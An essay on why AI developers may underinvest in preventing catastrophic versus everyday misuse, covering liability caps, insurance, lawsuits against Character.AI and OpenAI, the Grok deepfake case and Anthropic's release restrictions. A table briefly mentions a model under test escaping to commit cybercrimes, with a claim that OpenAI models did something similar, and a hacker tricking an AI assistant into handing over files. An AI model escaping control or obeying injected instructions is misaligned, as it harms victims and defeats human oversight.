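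A developer that sells access to a model is in a similar position. The developer and its customer both gain from the sale, but if the model also makes a large cyberattack more likely, that risk falls mostly on hospitals and banks that deal with neither of them. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance, lists large-scale social disruption and threats to national security among the externalities that markets handle poorly. Some of the people at risk have not yet been born, so they cannot bargain or sue. A speech on extinction risk published by the Australian Treasury (2026) gives harm to later generations as one reason markets and governments probably spend too little on preventing extinction.

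Benefits can be external as well. Friedman (2025) points out in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* that once a developer releases a tool for keeping models under control, others can easily copy it. The developer pays for all of the research but gets only part of the benefit.

The usual remedy for a harmful externality is liability. If the factory has to pay to treat its neighbour's cough, that harm becomes one of its own costs. Trout (2025) explains in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that, with perfect courts and perfectly informed firms, each firm would take care up to the point where one more dollar of precaution prevents one dollar of harm. But this works only if the firm can pay for all the harm it does.

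### A firm can lose only what it has

A firm is judgment-proof if it can't pay for all the harm it may cause. Even a very rich company is judgment-proof if the harm is large enough.

Suppose a firm is worth W, and its model has a probability p of causing harm L each year. Society expects to lose p × L a year. The firm expects to lose at most p times the smaller of L and W. If L is less than W, the two expected losses can be equal. Any harm beyond W costs the firm nothing.

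*AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (Baker, 2026) quotes an example from Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who has since joined OpenAI. In the example, someone uses an Anthropic model in a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage when Anthropic is worth $800 billion. The company would be insolvent long before it had paid for the damage, so Ball sees "little incentive" for it to prevent such an attack if prevention is costly now.

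Ball gives no probability. If the probability is 0.1% a year (an invented figure), society's expected loss is $5 billion a year and the firm's is $0.8 billion. A safeguard that costs $2 billion a year and halves the probability would cut society's expected loss by $2.5 billion a year, so it is worth buying. It would cut the firm's expected loss by only $0.4 billion, so a firm that cares only about money wouldn't buy it.

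Anthropic's value has risen a great deal since Ball wrote. Katie Couric Media's *Anthropic’s Record $2 Trillion Stock Market Listing Highlights the Growing Risks* (2026) puts it at $2 trillion in October. At that value the safeguard saves the firm $1 billion a year, which is still less than it costs. The firm would have to be worth $4 trillion for the safeguard to pay for itself.

Baker thinks the cap is lower than the firm's full value. Much of that value is goodwill, so he assumes that claims of $400 billion would bankrupt a firm worth $800 billion, and he treats $400 billion as the most it can lose. He seems to confuse what the victims can collect, which may be only $400 billion, with what the shareholders lose, which is all $800 billion. The shareholders' loss is what gives the firm a reason to be careful.

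Baker's more useful point is that the first money spent on safety usually does the most good. In his example, an attack has a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the expected loss is $500 million for society but $40 million for the firm under his cap. The firm would choose to spend $13.3 million, which cuts its own expected loss to $8.7 million and society's to about $109 million. (Baker gives $122 million, which seems to include the money spent.) The firm therefore removes nearly four-fifths of the risk out of self-interest alone. If it spent $35.2 million, the best amount for society, society's expected loss would fall to only $8.7 million. Ball's "little incentive" is therefore too strong in general, although the remaining harm can still be very large.

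The examples so far assume that the firm is liable whenever its model contributes to the attack, but under ordinary negligence law, a firm that took reasonable care owes nothing. If a court would accept the $2 billion safeguard as reasonable care, buying it would remove all of the firm's legal risk instead of half. That would be worth $0.8 billion a year to a firm valued at $800 billion and $2 billion a year to one valued at $2 trillion, so the larger firm would just break even. But nobody knows yet what a court would consider reasonable care for a frontier developer.

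#### How large does the disaster have to be?

Friedman compares possible AI disasters with the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the US an estimated $16 trillion, and Hurricane Katrina, which did about $125 billion of damage. He doubts that any AI firm could pay for harm on this scale. He is clearly right about the pandemic. But a company worth $2 trillion might be able to raise $125 billion, about 6% of its value, although its shares would probably fall just when it needed to sell them.

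SB 53's threshold of $1 billion in property damage is only 0.05% of Anthropic's October valuation. Judgment-proofness (being unable to pay the damages owed) therefore can't explain why one of the largest developers would neglect a disaster that barely meets the statute's definition. It matters for smaller developers and for the very worst disasters.

But a firm that a disaster would probably bankrupt spends partly its victims' money on safety, because they would otherwise collect it. The economist Steven Shavell, in a 2005 paper on judgment-proofness that Trout quotes, says that for such a firm "care effectively becomes cheaper". In theory, it could take too much care. This hardly matters for rare disasters, because if the probability p of a disaster is 0.1%, only about a tenth of a cent of every dollar spent on safety would have gone to victims.

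Trout reports strong evidence that judgment-proof firms take less care with environmental hazards, and cites Judson Boomhower's 2019 paper on bankruptcy and drilling. This supports the theory, but it is only a rough guide to frontier AI, because one bad well can bankrupt a small driller, while it would take a historic disaster to bankrupt a company worth $2 trillion.

### A misuse filter that pays for itself

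The $2 billion safeguard can be compared with a filter that stops scammers from using a model to write to their targets. In this example, whose numbers are also invented, the filter costs $40 million a year, including sales lost when it blocks honest users by mistake. Each year it prevents $15 million in lawsuits and $45 million in lost profit from banks that would otherwise take their business elsewhere. Even if nobody at the firm cares about the victims, the firm gains $20 million a year by installing the filter.

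The cap plays no part here, because $60 million is a tiny fraction of what the firm is worth.

But in this example, the firm buys the filter mainly to avoid losing its contracts with the banks. If the banks didn't mind the misuse, the filter would save the firm only $15 million in lawsuits, and the firm would not buy it. Suppose the filter would have saved the scammers' targets $500 million. The firm would then let them lose that money to avoid a net cost of $25 million, even though it could easily afford the filter. So a firm can neglect everyday misuse for the same basic reason that it neglects catastrophes, even though it could pay for all of the damage.

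### Harm to customers and harm to outsiders

Trout separates product accidents, which harm customers, from non-product accidents, which harm third parties. He also separates small, frequent accidents from large, rare ones, which he puts at more than $100 million. His framework is about accidents, since a wrongdoer can't insure against the consequences of a deliberate attack. But who suffers matters just as much when the harm comes from misuse, so the table combines his examples with some cases of misuse.

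| | Customers suffer | Outsiders suffer |
|---|---|---|
| Small and frequent | A user follows a model's bad advice; a hacker tricks a business's AI assistant into handing over its files | A model reproduces somebody's copyrighted work; a scammer uses a model to deceive a stranger |
| Large and rare | A coding agent puts a bug into a major technology platform and shuts down many systems | A model under test escapes and commits major cybercrimes; an attacker releases an engineered virus |

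(Trout published the example of the escaping model in 2025, the year before OpenAI's models did something similar to Hugging Face.)

Customers can punish a seller without going to court by paying less for a product they expect to hurt them, or by buying a different one. Shavell and A. Mitchell Polinsky have argued that this pressure can partly or even completely replace liability for product accidents. It depends on buyers being able to tell how safe the product is, and Trout finds that the less they can tell, the further sellers' care tends to fall below the ideal level. A bank can check whether a coding agent writes faulty programs but can't easily check whether the agent will one day bring down a payment system, so market pressure may be weak for rare disasters even when customers are the victims.

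Customers may not press firms to prevent harm to outsiders, and may even favor weaker safeguards. If a biology filter keeps blocking a chemist's questions, the chemist may switch to a model without one. Some customers are scammers, who would pay extra for a model that never refuses.

Everyday misuse, like a catastrophe, can harm people who aren't a firm's customers. This was true of the Cambodian scam ring's victims, as it would be of the victims of an engineered virus, so the case for the hypothesis can't rest simply on whether customers are harmed. Firms have the strongest reasons to act on frequent harm to customers, but much of that harm comes from ordinary product failure. A firm that works hard to stop its chatbot from giving bad tax advice isn't showing that it cares about misuse.

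#### Which harm costs the firm more?

In Ball's example, the firm bears $800 billion of a $5 trillion loss, or 16%. At the October valuation, it would bear 40%. Without the lost contracts, the firm in the filter example bears $15 million of a $500 million loss, or 3%. In that case, the firm has more reason to prevent the cyberattack than the fraud for each dollar of expected harm.

In total, a firm also stands to lose more from the catastrophe than from everyday misuse. If a single developer had to repay every AI-related loss that the FBI recorded for 2025, it would owe $893 million, about the same as the $0.8 billion a year that Ball's firm expects to lose from the cyberattack. In reality, many developers' models contribute to those losses, and any one firm pays for little or none of them. A firm would have to lose a lot of business over misuse before the fraud cost it more than the attack.

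These comparisons depend on the invented probability. If p is 0.001% a year, the cyberattack's expected cost to the firm is $8 million, and fraud could easily weigh more. But the comparisons do show that the judgment-proof argument can't establish the hypothesis alone, because it compares the firm's interest with society's rather than two of the firm's own interests. The hypothesis needs another reason for firms to give disasters less weight than their expected cost justifies.

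### Reasons to discount a disaster further

The firm pays damages only if somebody can prove its model's part in the harm. If the chance of that is q, its expected legal cost is p × q × min(L, W), so a low q gives it less reason to prevent the harm. q is probably low for a virus that looks like a natural outbreak, but other disasters seem likely to have a higher q than everyday misuse does. Hardly anyone would pay for a long investigation into which chatbot wrote the messages behind a $40,000 scam, but several governments would investigate a $5 trillion cyberattack. A developer that runs the model on its own servers would also have logs they could seize. Open-weight models are harder to trace in both cases.

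The frequency of everyday misuse is a better argument for the hypothesis. A firm that receives complaints every week has to budget for them, and a manager who denies the problem will soon be proved wrong. Trout makes a similar point about frequent disasters, which would leave competing firms little room for overconfidence. Nothing comparable corrects a manager who thinks the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 0.01% when it is really 0.1%. At 0.01%, Ball's firm expects to lose $80 million a year, so the $2 billion safeguard seems far too expensive.

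Trout expects overconfidence among AI developers because the industry is young and has many venture-funded start-ups. He also mentions the winner's curse. If several developers each estimate how dangerous a new kind of model is, the first to release it is likely to be the one with the most optimistic estimate, and that estimate may well be the least accurate.

Executives who fear an AI catastrophe can still overrate their own company's ability to handle AI. AI executives are known for warning about catastrophe, and Friedman reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the risk of one caused by AI at between 10% and 25%. But when a company is deciding whether to buy a safeguard, its executives' confidence in the company matters more than their fear of AI in general.

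#### Short horizons

Ball's example uses an invented 0.1% annual chance of disaster, so a manager who stays for five years has about a 0.5% chance of seeing one. If the manager skips the safeguard, the decision has a 99.5% chance of looking like a $10 billion saving by the time they leave. Shareholders who want the firm to survive for decades should object, but they would need to know about a risk that even the firm can't measure.

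Delaying a release is also expensive. In a June 2026 post that Willison (2026) quotes, Ball argues that developers earn most of a frontier model's profit in the first few months after release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink. Suppose a model would earn $12 billion, spread evenly over the 24 weeks before competitors release theirs. Four extra weeks of safety testing would then cost the firm $2 billion, as much as the imaginary safeguard. A misuse filter rarely costs that much, because the firm can usually add or improve it while the model is on sale.

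#### Hope of rescue

Trout calls the last of these distortions charity hazard. A firm that expects the government to bail it out after a disaster will take less care to prevent one. If the shareholders of Ball's firm think there is an even chance that a bailout would save their whole investment, their expected loss drops from $0.8 billion a year to $0.4 billion. The prospect of a bailout doesn't reduce the expected loss from scams, because a scam doesn't threaten the firm's survival.

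Firms have some reason to hope for a government rescue. In the post that Willison quotes, Ball cites David Sacks, who led AI policy in the White House, as calling the building of AI infrastructure essential to the American economy. Governments have rescued companies with weaker claims to importance. But a rescue doesn't always protect a company's owners. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposes that Congress oversee the research side of these companies like a national laboratory, while computing becomes something like a public utility. The proposal is about companies that lose investors' support, but the government could do the same after a disaster. If the shareholders got nothing, they would have as much reason to avoid the disaster as they would without a rescue, even though the models and most of the jobs survived.

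### A disaster would ruin the firm too

The formula already accounts for the fact that no company wants to be destroyed, which is perhaps the simplest objection to the whole argument, because W is what the owners lose if the company is destroyed. The firm's value and p determine whether that loss is big enough to justify a safeguard that costs $2 billion a year and halves the risk of a $5 trillion attack.

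| Firm's value | Yearly chance of the attack | What the safeguard saves the firm | Is it worth buying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $800 billion | 0.1% | $0.4 billion | No |
| $2 trillion | 0.1% | $1 billion | No |
| $2 trillion | 0.2% | $2 billion | Breaks even |
| $800 billion | 0.5% | $2 billion | Breaks even |
| $2 trillion | 0.5% | $5 billion | Yes |

The reply therefore holds when the firm is very valuable, the disaster is fairly likely, or the precaution is cheap. Even at the lowest probability in the table, a firm worth $2 trillion would pay up to $1 billion a year to halve the risk. Nobody knows p to within a factor of two, so it is hard to say with much confidence which row describes a real company. The reply fails for expensive precautions, such as holding back a model for months, and for developers with much less to lose.

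Survival can also push a firm towards taking risks. Trout lists financial distress among the things that distort care. A start-up that will run out of money unless it releases its model this spring has little to lose from a disaster next year. (Competitors can put a healthy firm under similar pressure.)

The formula leaves out another reason for investors to care. A pension fund that owns a little of every large company would lose money on all its other shares in a $5 trillion cyberattack. If such funds owned the whole firm and most of the rest of the economy, they ought to want the $2 billion safeguard for nearly the same reason society does. In practice, they share ownership with founders, employees and early investors, who often have most of their wealth in that one company.

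If the disaster is human extinction, a company's owners die too, and limited liability can't protect them. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) argues that even this won't reliably deter people, because the risk to themselves can matter less to them than the benefits. Suppose an engineer would want $10,000 to accept an extra one-in-a-thousand chance of death, which is not unusual. If she cares about her family and friends enough to multiply that figure by a hundred, she would want $1 million. Her shares could easily gain more than that from a successful release. Taking the risk may be quite sensible by her own standards, but it also falls on billions of other people who get none of the gain.

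### Reputation

A disaster can cost a firm much more than the damages it pays. If an attack does $10 billion of harm and customers leave the developer, its shareholders might lose $100 billion, which would give the firm more than enough reason to prevent the attack. Fear of scandal can therefore motivate a firm to prevent serious disasters that it could survive.

Reputational damage adds nothing to a firm's loss from the largest harms. The firm's worth, W, already includes the value of its reputation, so a firm that goes bankrupt has already lost that value.

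A disaster would also damage the whole industry's reputation. Trout imagines an AI version of Three Mile Island, the 1979 accident at an American nuclear power station that helped turn the public against nuclear energy. If every developer lost half its value after such an event, the one that caused it would bear only its own loss. Its competitors' losses would be another externality. Every developer has a reason to want the others to be careful, but would like them to pay for that care.

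The danger a model poses can even be good for its developer's business. CSIS's *Who Pays?*, an analysis of the economic effects of AI-powered cyberattacks, describes Anthropic as both the largest threat to cybersecurity and the main supplier of the solution. If a model that is good at hacking makes banks want one that is good at defence, the developer may earn back some of what the danger costs it. It can do so when a steady stream of attacks frightens customers, but not after an attack that ruins the developer.

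### Founders and staff who care about more than profit

The argument so far assumes a firm that cares only about money, but some people who run AI companies plainly care about other things. In Ball's example, the safeguard costs the firm $1.6 billion a year more than it saves, or $1 billion at the October valuation. A founder who believes the safeguard halves the chance of a $5 trillion disaster might well pay that.

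Motives of this kind help most when the people who hold them control the decision and think their restraint will make a difference. The second condition is often harder to meet. AI Impacts argues that even people who care unusually strongly about humanity's future may go ahead, because stopping achieves little if somebody else will build the system anyway. Friedman quotes Elon Musk, who described "dragging my feet" on AI and humanoid robots until he concluded they would arrive with or without him.

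Anthropic took a more cautious version of this position in June 2026, days after filing confidentially to go public. Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that the company suggested the world might benefit from slower AI development if its peers around the world agreed and somebody could enforce the agreement. Critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by calling them dangerous. Even if the company was sincere, it was offering to slow down together with its competitors, which is a much smaller sacrifice than slowing down alone.

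People's consciences may also favour victims they can see. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, an essay by a microeconomics teacher, borrows Smith's example of a distant earthquake. In Smith's original, a man who expected to lose his little finger the next day would not sleep, but he would sleep soundly after hearing that an earthquake had killed everyone in China. Smith added that the same man would be horrified at the idea of letting those people die to save his finger.

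A decision about a safeguard usually looks like a small change in an uncertain probability rather than that second choice, and nobody knows yet whom it might save. An employee who investigates scams, by contrast, may read the messages in which a particular person sends away their savings. If conscience works as Smith thought, it could lead a company to do more about fraud than its profits justify, while doing less to close the gap on catastrophes. The people most concerned about catastrophes may also have less control once a company is public, since many of its new shareholders will have bought shares only to make money.

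## Do customers, courts, insurers and investors make firms prevent misuse?

Outside pressure has made AI companies restrict features, ban whole groups of users and tighten age checks. That pressure has been strongest when someone could show which company's product was involved, whether or not the victims were its customers. Insurers and investors have had little visible effect. Anthropic's decisions to hold back its strongest models are harder to explain by outside pressure, because they were mainly meant to prevent disasters that have not happened.

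### Grok and the loss of two markets

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X had its built-in chatbot, Grok, alter photographs of real people. They needed only a picture and a few words to make anyone, including a child, appear undressed. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. Countries define such images differently, and Australia's online safety regulator said the child-related examples it had reviewed did not meet the Australian legal threshold for such material, according to The Jakarta Post (2026).

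Indonesia and Malaysia blocked access to Grok within weeks, as Fortune (2026) reported. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on January 12. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) puts the maximum fine at £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. A company with £2 billion in qualifying revenue could owe £200 million, far more than SB 53's $1 million per violation. In the worst cases, a court can also order advertisers and payment providers to withdraw from a platform, or internet providers to block it.

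xAI, which develops Grok, responded in stages. It began by limiting the image tool to paying subscribers, which probably made abusers easier to identify but also meant that they were now paying customers. A few days later X said that Grok would stop "undressing" real people in places where this is illegal, according to IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026). Because X tied the limit to local law, it was probably responding to the threat of enforcement more than to the harm itself.

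Ofcom welcomed the change but kept investigating, according to the law firm CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit images were still on the platform. In October, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that Grok had kept making sexualised images even when users said the people in them had not consented.

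By mid-October, nine months into the investigation, Ofcom had reached no finding and imposed no fine. The one clear change it had won was to X's age checks, which had let some accounts reach pornography without proving their age. X fixed this as soon as Ofcom raised it, but the fault arose only under specific conditions and had no direct connection with the reports about Grok. X was much slower to control what its image tool would make.

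The investigation also depends on X being a social network. Ofcom can't pursue the standalone Grok service for producing illegal images, because the Online Safety Act doesn't cover that kind of image generation, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*. A developer with the same image tool and no social network might not have faced this investigation.

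#### Some customers want the misuse

According to internal documents that Vergnolle cites, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Grok ended that year with an estimated 83.5 million monthly users. EU law required X to assess its risks every year, but none of its three reports mentioned Grok, and one classed the spread of child abuse images as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that the company removed safeguards, or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. Vergnolle also cites a Le Monde article reporting that French prosecutors suspect Elon Musk, who controls X, of encouraging the controversy to inflate the company's value. That is only a suspicion, but it points to a real weakness in market pressure, since a firm whose permissive image tool attracts users would lose business by adding a filter.

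The pressure on Grok came mainly from governments that control access to their markets. Businesses that publicly dropped a developer because criminals had used its model against strangers are much harder to find. Some may have done so privately, since companies rarely announce why they change suppliers. But the lost contracts that would justify the cost of a fraud filter are still mostly hypothetical.

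The European Commission's investigation of X was still open in December 2026, when an EU ban on AI tools that digitally undress people took effect. Vergnolle doubts that a new rule will help more than enforcing the old ones vigorously. The Grok case somewhat supports this view, because X was already legally required to assess its risks but left Grok out of the assessment.

### Lawsuits by users and their families

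Courts have also moved slowly, but the threat of a trial has greatly changed at least one product. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. Other families later sued as well. A year after Garcia's suit, Character.AI announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. Fortune (2025) reported that the ban would take full effect by November 25, that these users would be limited to two hours a day until then, and that the company was also introducing age checks.

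That change was expensive for a company whose product is conversation, and it came before any verdict or the defendants' agreement to settle in January 2026. A federal court in Florida then dismissed the Garcia case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that lawyers for the families and Character.AI declined to comment, so outsiders can't tell how much the deaths cost the companies.

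Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) attributes the ban to both growing pressure from lawmakers and many lawsuits. The effects of the two are hard to separate because legislators and judges were hearing about the same deaths.

OpenAI faces many more cases. In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve of them, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes the plaintiffs' summary of eight of the cases, five of which concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. OpenAI has denied that its products caused the death of the youngest,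 Adam Raine, and said it was working with mental health professionals to strengthen ChatGPT's protections.

In October eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on the same day. The states mainly accuse the company of claiming its products were safe when they were harmful, especially to children (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Florida had brought similar claims in June, so OpenAI may have to defend itself in nine state courts at once. Even if it wins most of the cases, it will have to spend a lot of money and hand over many documents.

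The states also raise more distant dangers in their complaints. They mention OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research, and Iowa makes a separate claim about the testing of autonomous agents. A company that makes a promise about catastrophic risk may therefore have to answer for it in a consumer protection case. It could reduce that legal risk by keeping the promise, but promising less in future would cost less money.

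### When a user harms somebody else

Several plaintiffs are not customers of the company they are suing. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. The judge ordered the company to keep his account blocked and give her lawyers his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. OpenAI said it had suspended the account when it first learned of the situation, a day before she sued. Her lawyer said the company had refused to act for months.

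A federal judge in California also let a lawsuit go ahead against OpenAI over a man who killed his mother and then himself, as Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports. The procedural ruling addressed whether the case overlapped too much with others in state court, not whether OpenAI is liable for the deaths.

Two cases about shootings depend on what OpenAI knew. Victims and their families sued the company after a deadly attack at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, arguing that it could have prevented the attack (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School*, 2026). The province also sued, alleging that staff flagged the shooter's messages as dangerous and recommended telling the police, but that the company's leaders refused (Law360, *British Columbia Joins In Blaming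 OpenAI In School Shooting*). A California judge has since ordered the release of the shooter's ChatGPT conversations (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026).

In the other case, over a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* describes the company's request to dismiss the suit.

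Together, these cases could discourage developers from reading threatening messages, if liability applies only when staff have read them. That incentive disappears if courts also hold developers responsible for what they should have noticed. A company that didn't monitor its users would then have a weak defence, particularly if its competitors monitored theirs.

### What a court would treat as reasonable care

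Most of these cases will depend partly on negligence, so the victims must show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm.

Courts have little experience deciding what reasonable care means for a chatbot, so judges and juries look elsewhere for guidance. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that courts generally treat failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. Courts may treat breach of a safety statute as conclusive if the legislature passed it to protect people from the kind of harm that occurred. Plaintiffs make this argument about statutes in four of the eight cases in the San Francisco summary.

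Published standards can therefore matter even when they are voluntary. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency. Nobody fines a company for ignoring the framework, but a victim's lawyer could ask why the company did so.

Following common practice does not always satisfy the duty of care, however. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which a tugboat had no working radio receiver. Few tugboats had one, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo lost without one. Suppose an age check would cost every chatbot company $5 million a year and prevent $20 million of harm at each. By the same reasoning, a court might find all of them negligent for not having one.

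Character.AI's ban may raise the standard for its competitors in this way. It shows that the precaution is feasible, although one company's policy does not make an industry custom. As more companies adopt similar bans, the rest will find it harder to argue that doing nothing was reasonable.

The safety frameworks that SB 53 requires would probably help these families less. SB 53 is about catastrophes, so a company that broke it has not obviously broken a law meant to protect a depressed teenager. The frameworks would be much more useful to victims of a large cyberattack. Even then, a company that had followed its framework could still be held liable, because courts usually treat compliance with regulation as necessary but not sufficient for avoiding liability.

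When a model is misused, its developer can also argue that the criminal, not the model, caused the harm. Van der Merwe and colleagues say that courts now tend to accept this argument only if the misuse was unforeseeable, which is harder to show for companies that regularly publish reports about misuse. But courts have shielded some gun manufacturers from liability even for foreseeable shootings, and states may differ in how they treat AI.

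The answers may also take years. Most viable claims settle before judgment, and Garcia's settled after about fifteen months, without a verdict that other companies could learn from. Long litigation can still deter companies, since it is expensive and embarrassing whoever wins.

### Insurance has a gap where it could help most

An insurer could press a developer to prevent misuse by charging more when safeguards are weak, or by refusing cover until they improve. But an insured firm bears less of the loss from misuse, so it has less reason to be careful, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurance makes a firm safer only if the insurer's pressure outweighs this effect.

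Insurers can also refuse to cover the risk. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to exclude generative AI from businesses' general liability policies using standard wording from Verisk, a company that drafts policy forms. Suppose a pharmacy with such an exclusion runs a chatbot that tells a customer to take a dangerous dose. The pharmacy would have to pay the claim itself or try to recover the money from the chatbot's developer. If enough pharmacies wanted the developer to promise in advance to cover such claims, the exclusion would put some pressure on the developer. There is no public sign yet that this has led any developer to change a safeguard.

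An insurance exclusion removes moral hazard, because the developer pays for the harm it causes, but it also gives insurers no reason to inspect the developer's safeguards. If the harm is more than the developer can pay, victims won't be fully compensated.

Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, expects insurers to do little extra to prevent small losses or harm to customers, because market forces already reinforce liability in those cases. Insurers could do much more to prevent large accidents that hurt outsiders, but policies typically exclude these catastrophic risks, and Trout does not expect suitable cover to appear without government intervention.

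Another reason fraud falls outside this pressure is that liability insurance pays only for claims against the policyholder. If scam victims don't sue the developer, its insurer loses nothing and has no reason to ask about the developer's fraud filters.

### Investors read 69,800 words of warnings

In the filing for its stock market listing, published in October 2026, Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the filing also lists risks involving the Pentagon and the reputation of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The risk section is 90 pages long, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026).

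Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words in Anthropic's filing, against 15,600 in Meta's. The comparison is a little unfair, because Meta went public in 2012 and filings seem to have grown longer since. Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers and poses no obvious catastrophic risk, used 50,400.

The warnings in Anthropic's IPO filing are poor evidence of what motivates the company. Shareholders can sue a company for leaving out an important risk, so its lawyers have good reason to list every risk they can. Warning of a catastrophe also doesn't commit the company to preventing one. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing says little about the risks to people other than investors, and calls for a second kind of prospectus.

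Investors were willing to value Anthropic at about $2 trillion despite its warnings of catastrophic risk. They may think a catastrophe is very unlikely, or they may not know how to price the risk. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Warns of “Catastrophic or Existential Risks To Humanity” Ahead of IPO* (2026) describes gauging the promise and peril of such technology as a unique challenge for public-market investors.

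Better information would not necessarily make investors push for more safety. The hypothetical safeguard costs $2 billion a year and saves a $2 trillion firm $1 billion a year in expected losses. If investors value the firm at 20 times its yearly profit, those who ignore the risk of disaster will estimate that the safeguard reduces the firm's value by $40 billion, or 2%. Those who estimate the risk correctly will put the reduction at $20 billion, or 1%. Both groups would prefer the firm not to buy the safeguard.

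The hypothetical fraud filter, which makes the firm $20 million a year, would add $400 million, or 0.02%, to its value. Shareholders wouldn't notice a gain that small, so they are unlikely to press for either precaution, although a scandal the size of Grok's could get their attention.

### Why did Anthropic hold back its models?

Anthropic has restricted its products several times without a court or regulator ordering it to. In April 2026 it limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations. In June it put Fable 5, a model of the same class, on general sale with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model, according to its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026).

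By November Anthropic was selling one model in two forms. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026), anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations working in those fields can apply for Mythos. At the end of the month Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved.

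Fear of a disaster is the simplest explanation for the first decision, to hold back Mythos Preview. The model was unusually good at exploiting software flaws, and Anthropic restricted it during the months when, according to Dean Ball, a new model earns most of its profit. But profit could also explain some of the decision, because withholding a model as too dangerous to sell attracts publicity, and a hospital attack carried out with it would have been very bad for business. Regulation is a weaker explanation because federal officials began to consider compulsory reviews only after the restriction, though Anthropic may have anticipated them.

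Anthropic put Fable 5 on sale about two months later, but the timing doesn't show whether fear or profit alone motivated it. A frightened company would have waited until its safeguards were ready, which Anthropic's were by then, but a company interested only in profit would also have wanted to release its model then, because competitors were catching up.

Offering two versions makes more obvious commercial sense. A strict filter on every account drives away honest biologists and security engineers, and a separate product for vetted organisations wins some of them back. Profit explains why Anthropic sells the same model without Fable's filters, though it doesn't fully explain why those filters are so strict. The arrangement depends on Anthropic knowing who its customers are, but its own misuse report describes one user who reached Claude through an unauthorised reseller.

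The pause probably cost the company little at first, although it looks like the largest sacrifice. The company was giving up a future product while its newest one, Fable 5.2, was still earning money after only three weeks on sale. Amodei used the same essay to propose legislation, shortly after an election that made a federal law more likely. He may have hoped to influence that law or be ready for it, as well as to prevent misuse.

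A harder test of Anthropic's motives would come if a competitor released a clearly stronger model and customers began to leave. If Anthropic still waited for better filters, with no law requiring it to, short-term profit would be a poor explanation. If it resumed releases with much the same filters, fear of disaster would be a poor explanation. Until something like that happens, the public evidence isn't enough to distinguish the motives, and the decision-makers may well have had all of them.

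These restrictions still count against the idea that firms care mainly about everyday misuse. The safeguards on Fable are aimed at hacking and biological attacks rather than romance scams, and of those two targets, only hacking is partly an everyday problem. But concern about fraud has delayed a model before. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, and its announcement listed online impersonation and automated phishing among the possible abuses.

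### Customers, strangers and scam victims

Firms can face strong pressure whether or not the victims are their customers. The families of chatbot users won the most drastic product change. Grok's victims were mostly not xAI customers, but within weeks two governments were blocking the service and several more were investigating it.

| Harm | Who suffers | Can outsiders trace it to a model? | Pressure on the firm | What changed |
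|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI's conversations with teenagers | Users | Yes, from saved chats | Lawsuits and lawmakers | No open-ended chats for under-18s |
| Sexualised images made with Grok | Mostly strangers | Yes, many appeared on X | Blocked services and investigations | Partial limits on the tool |
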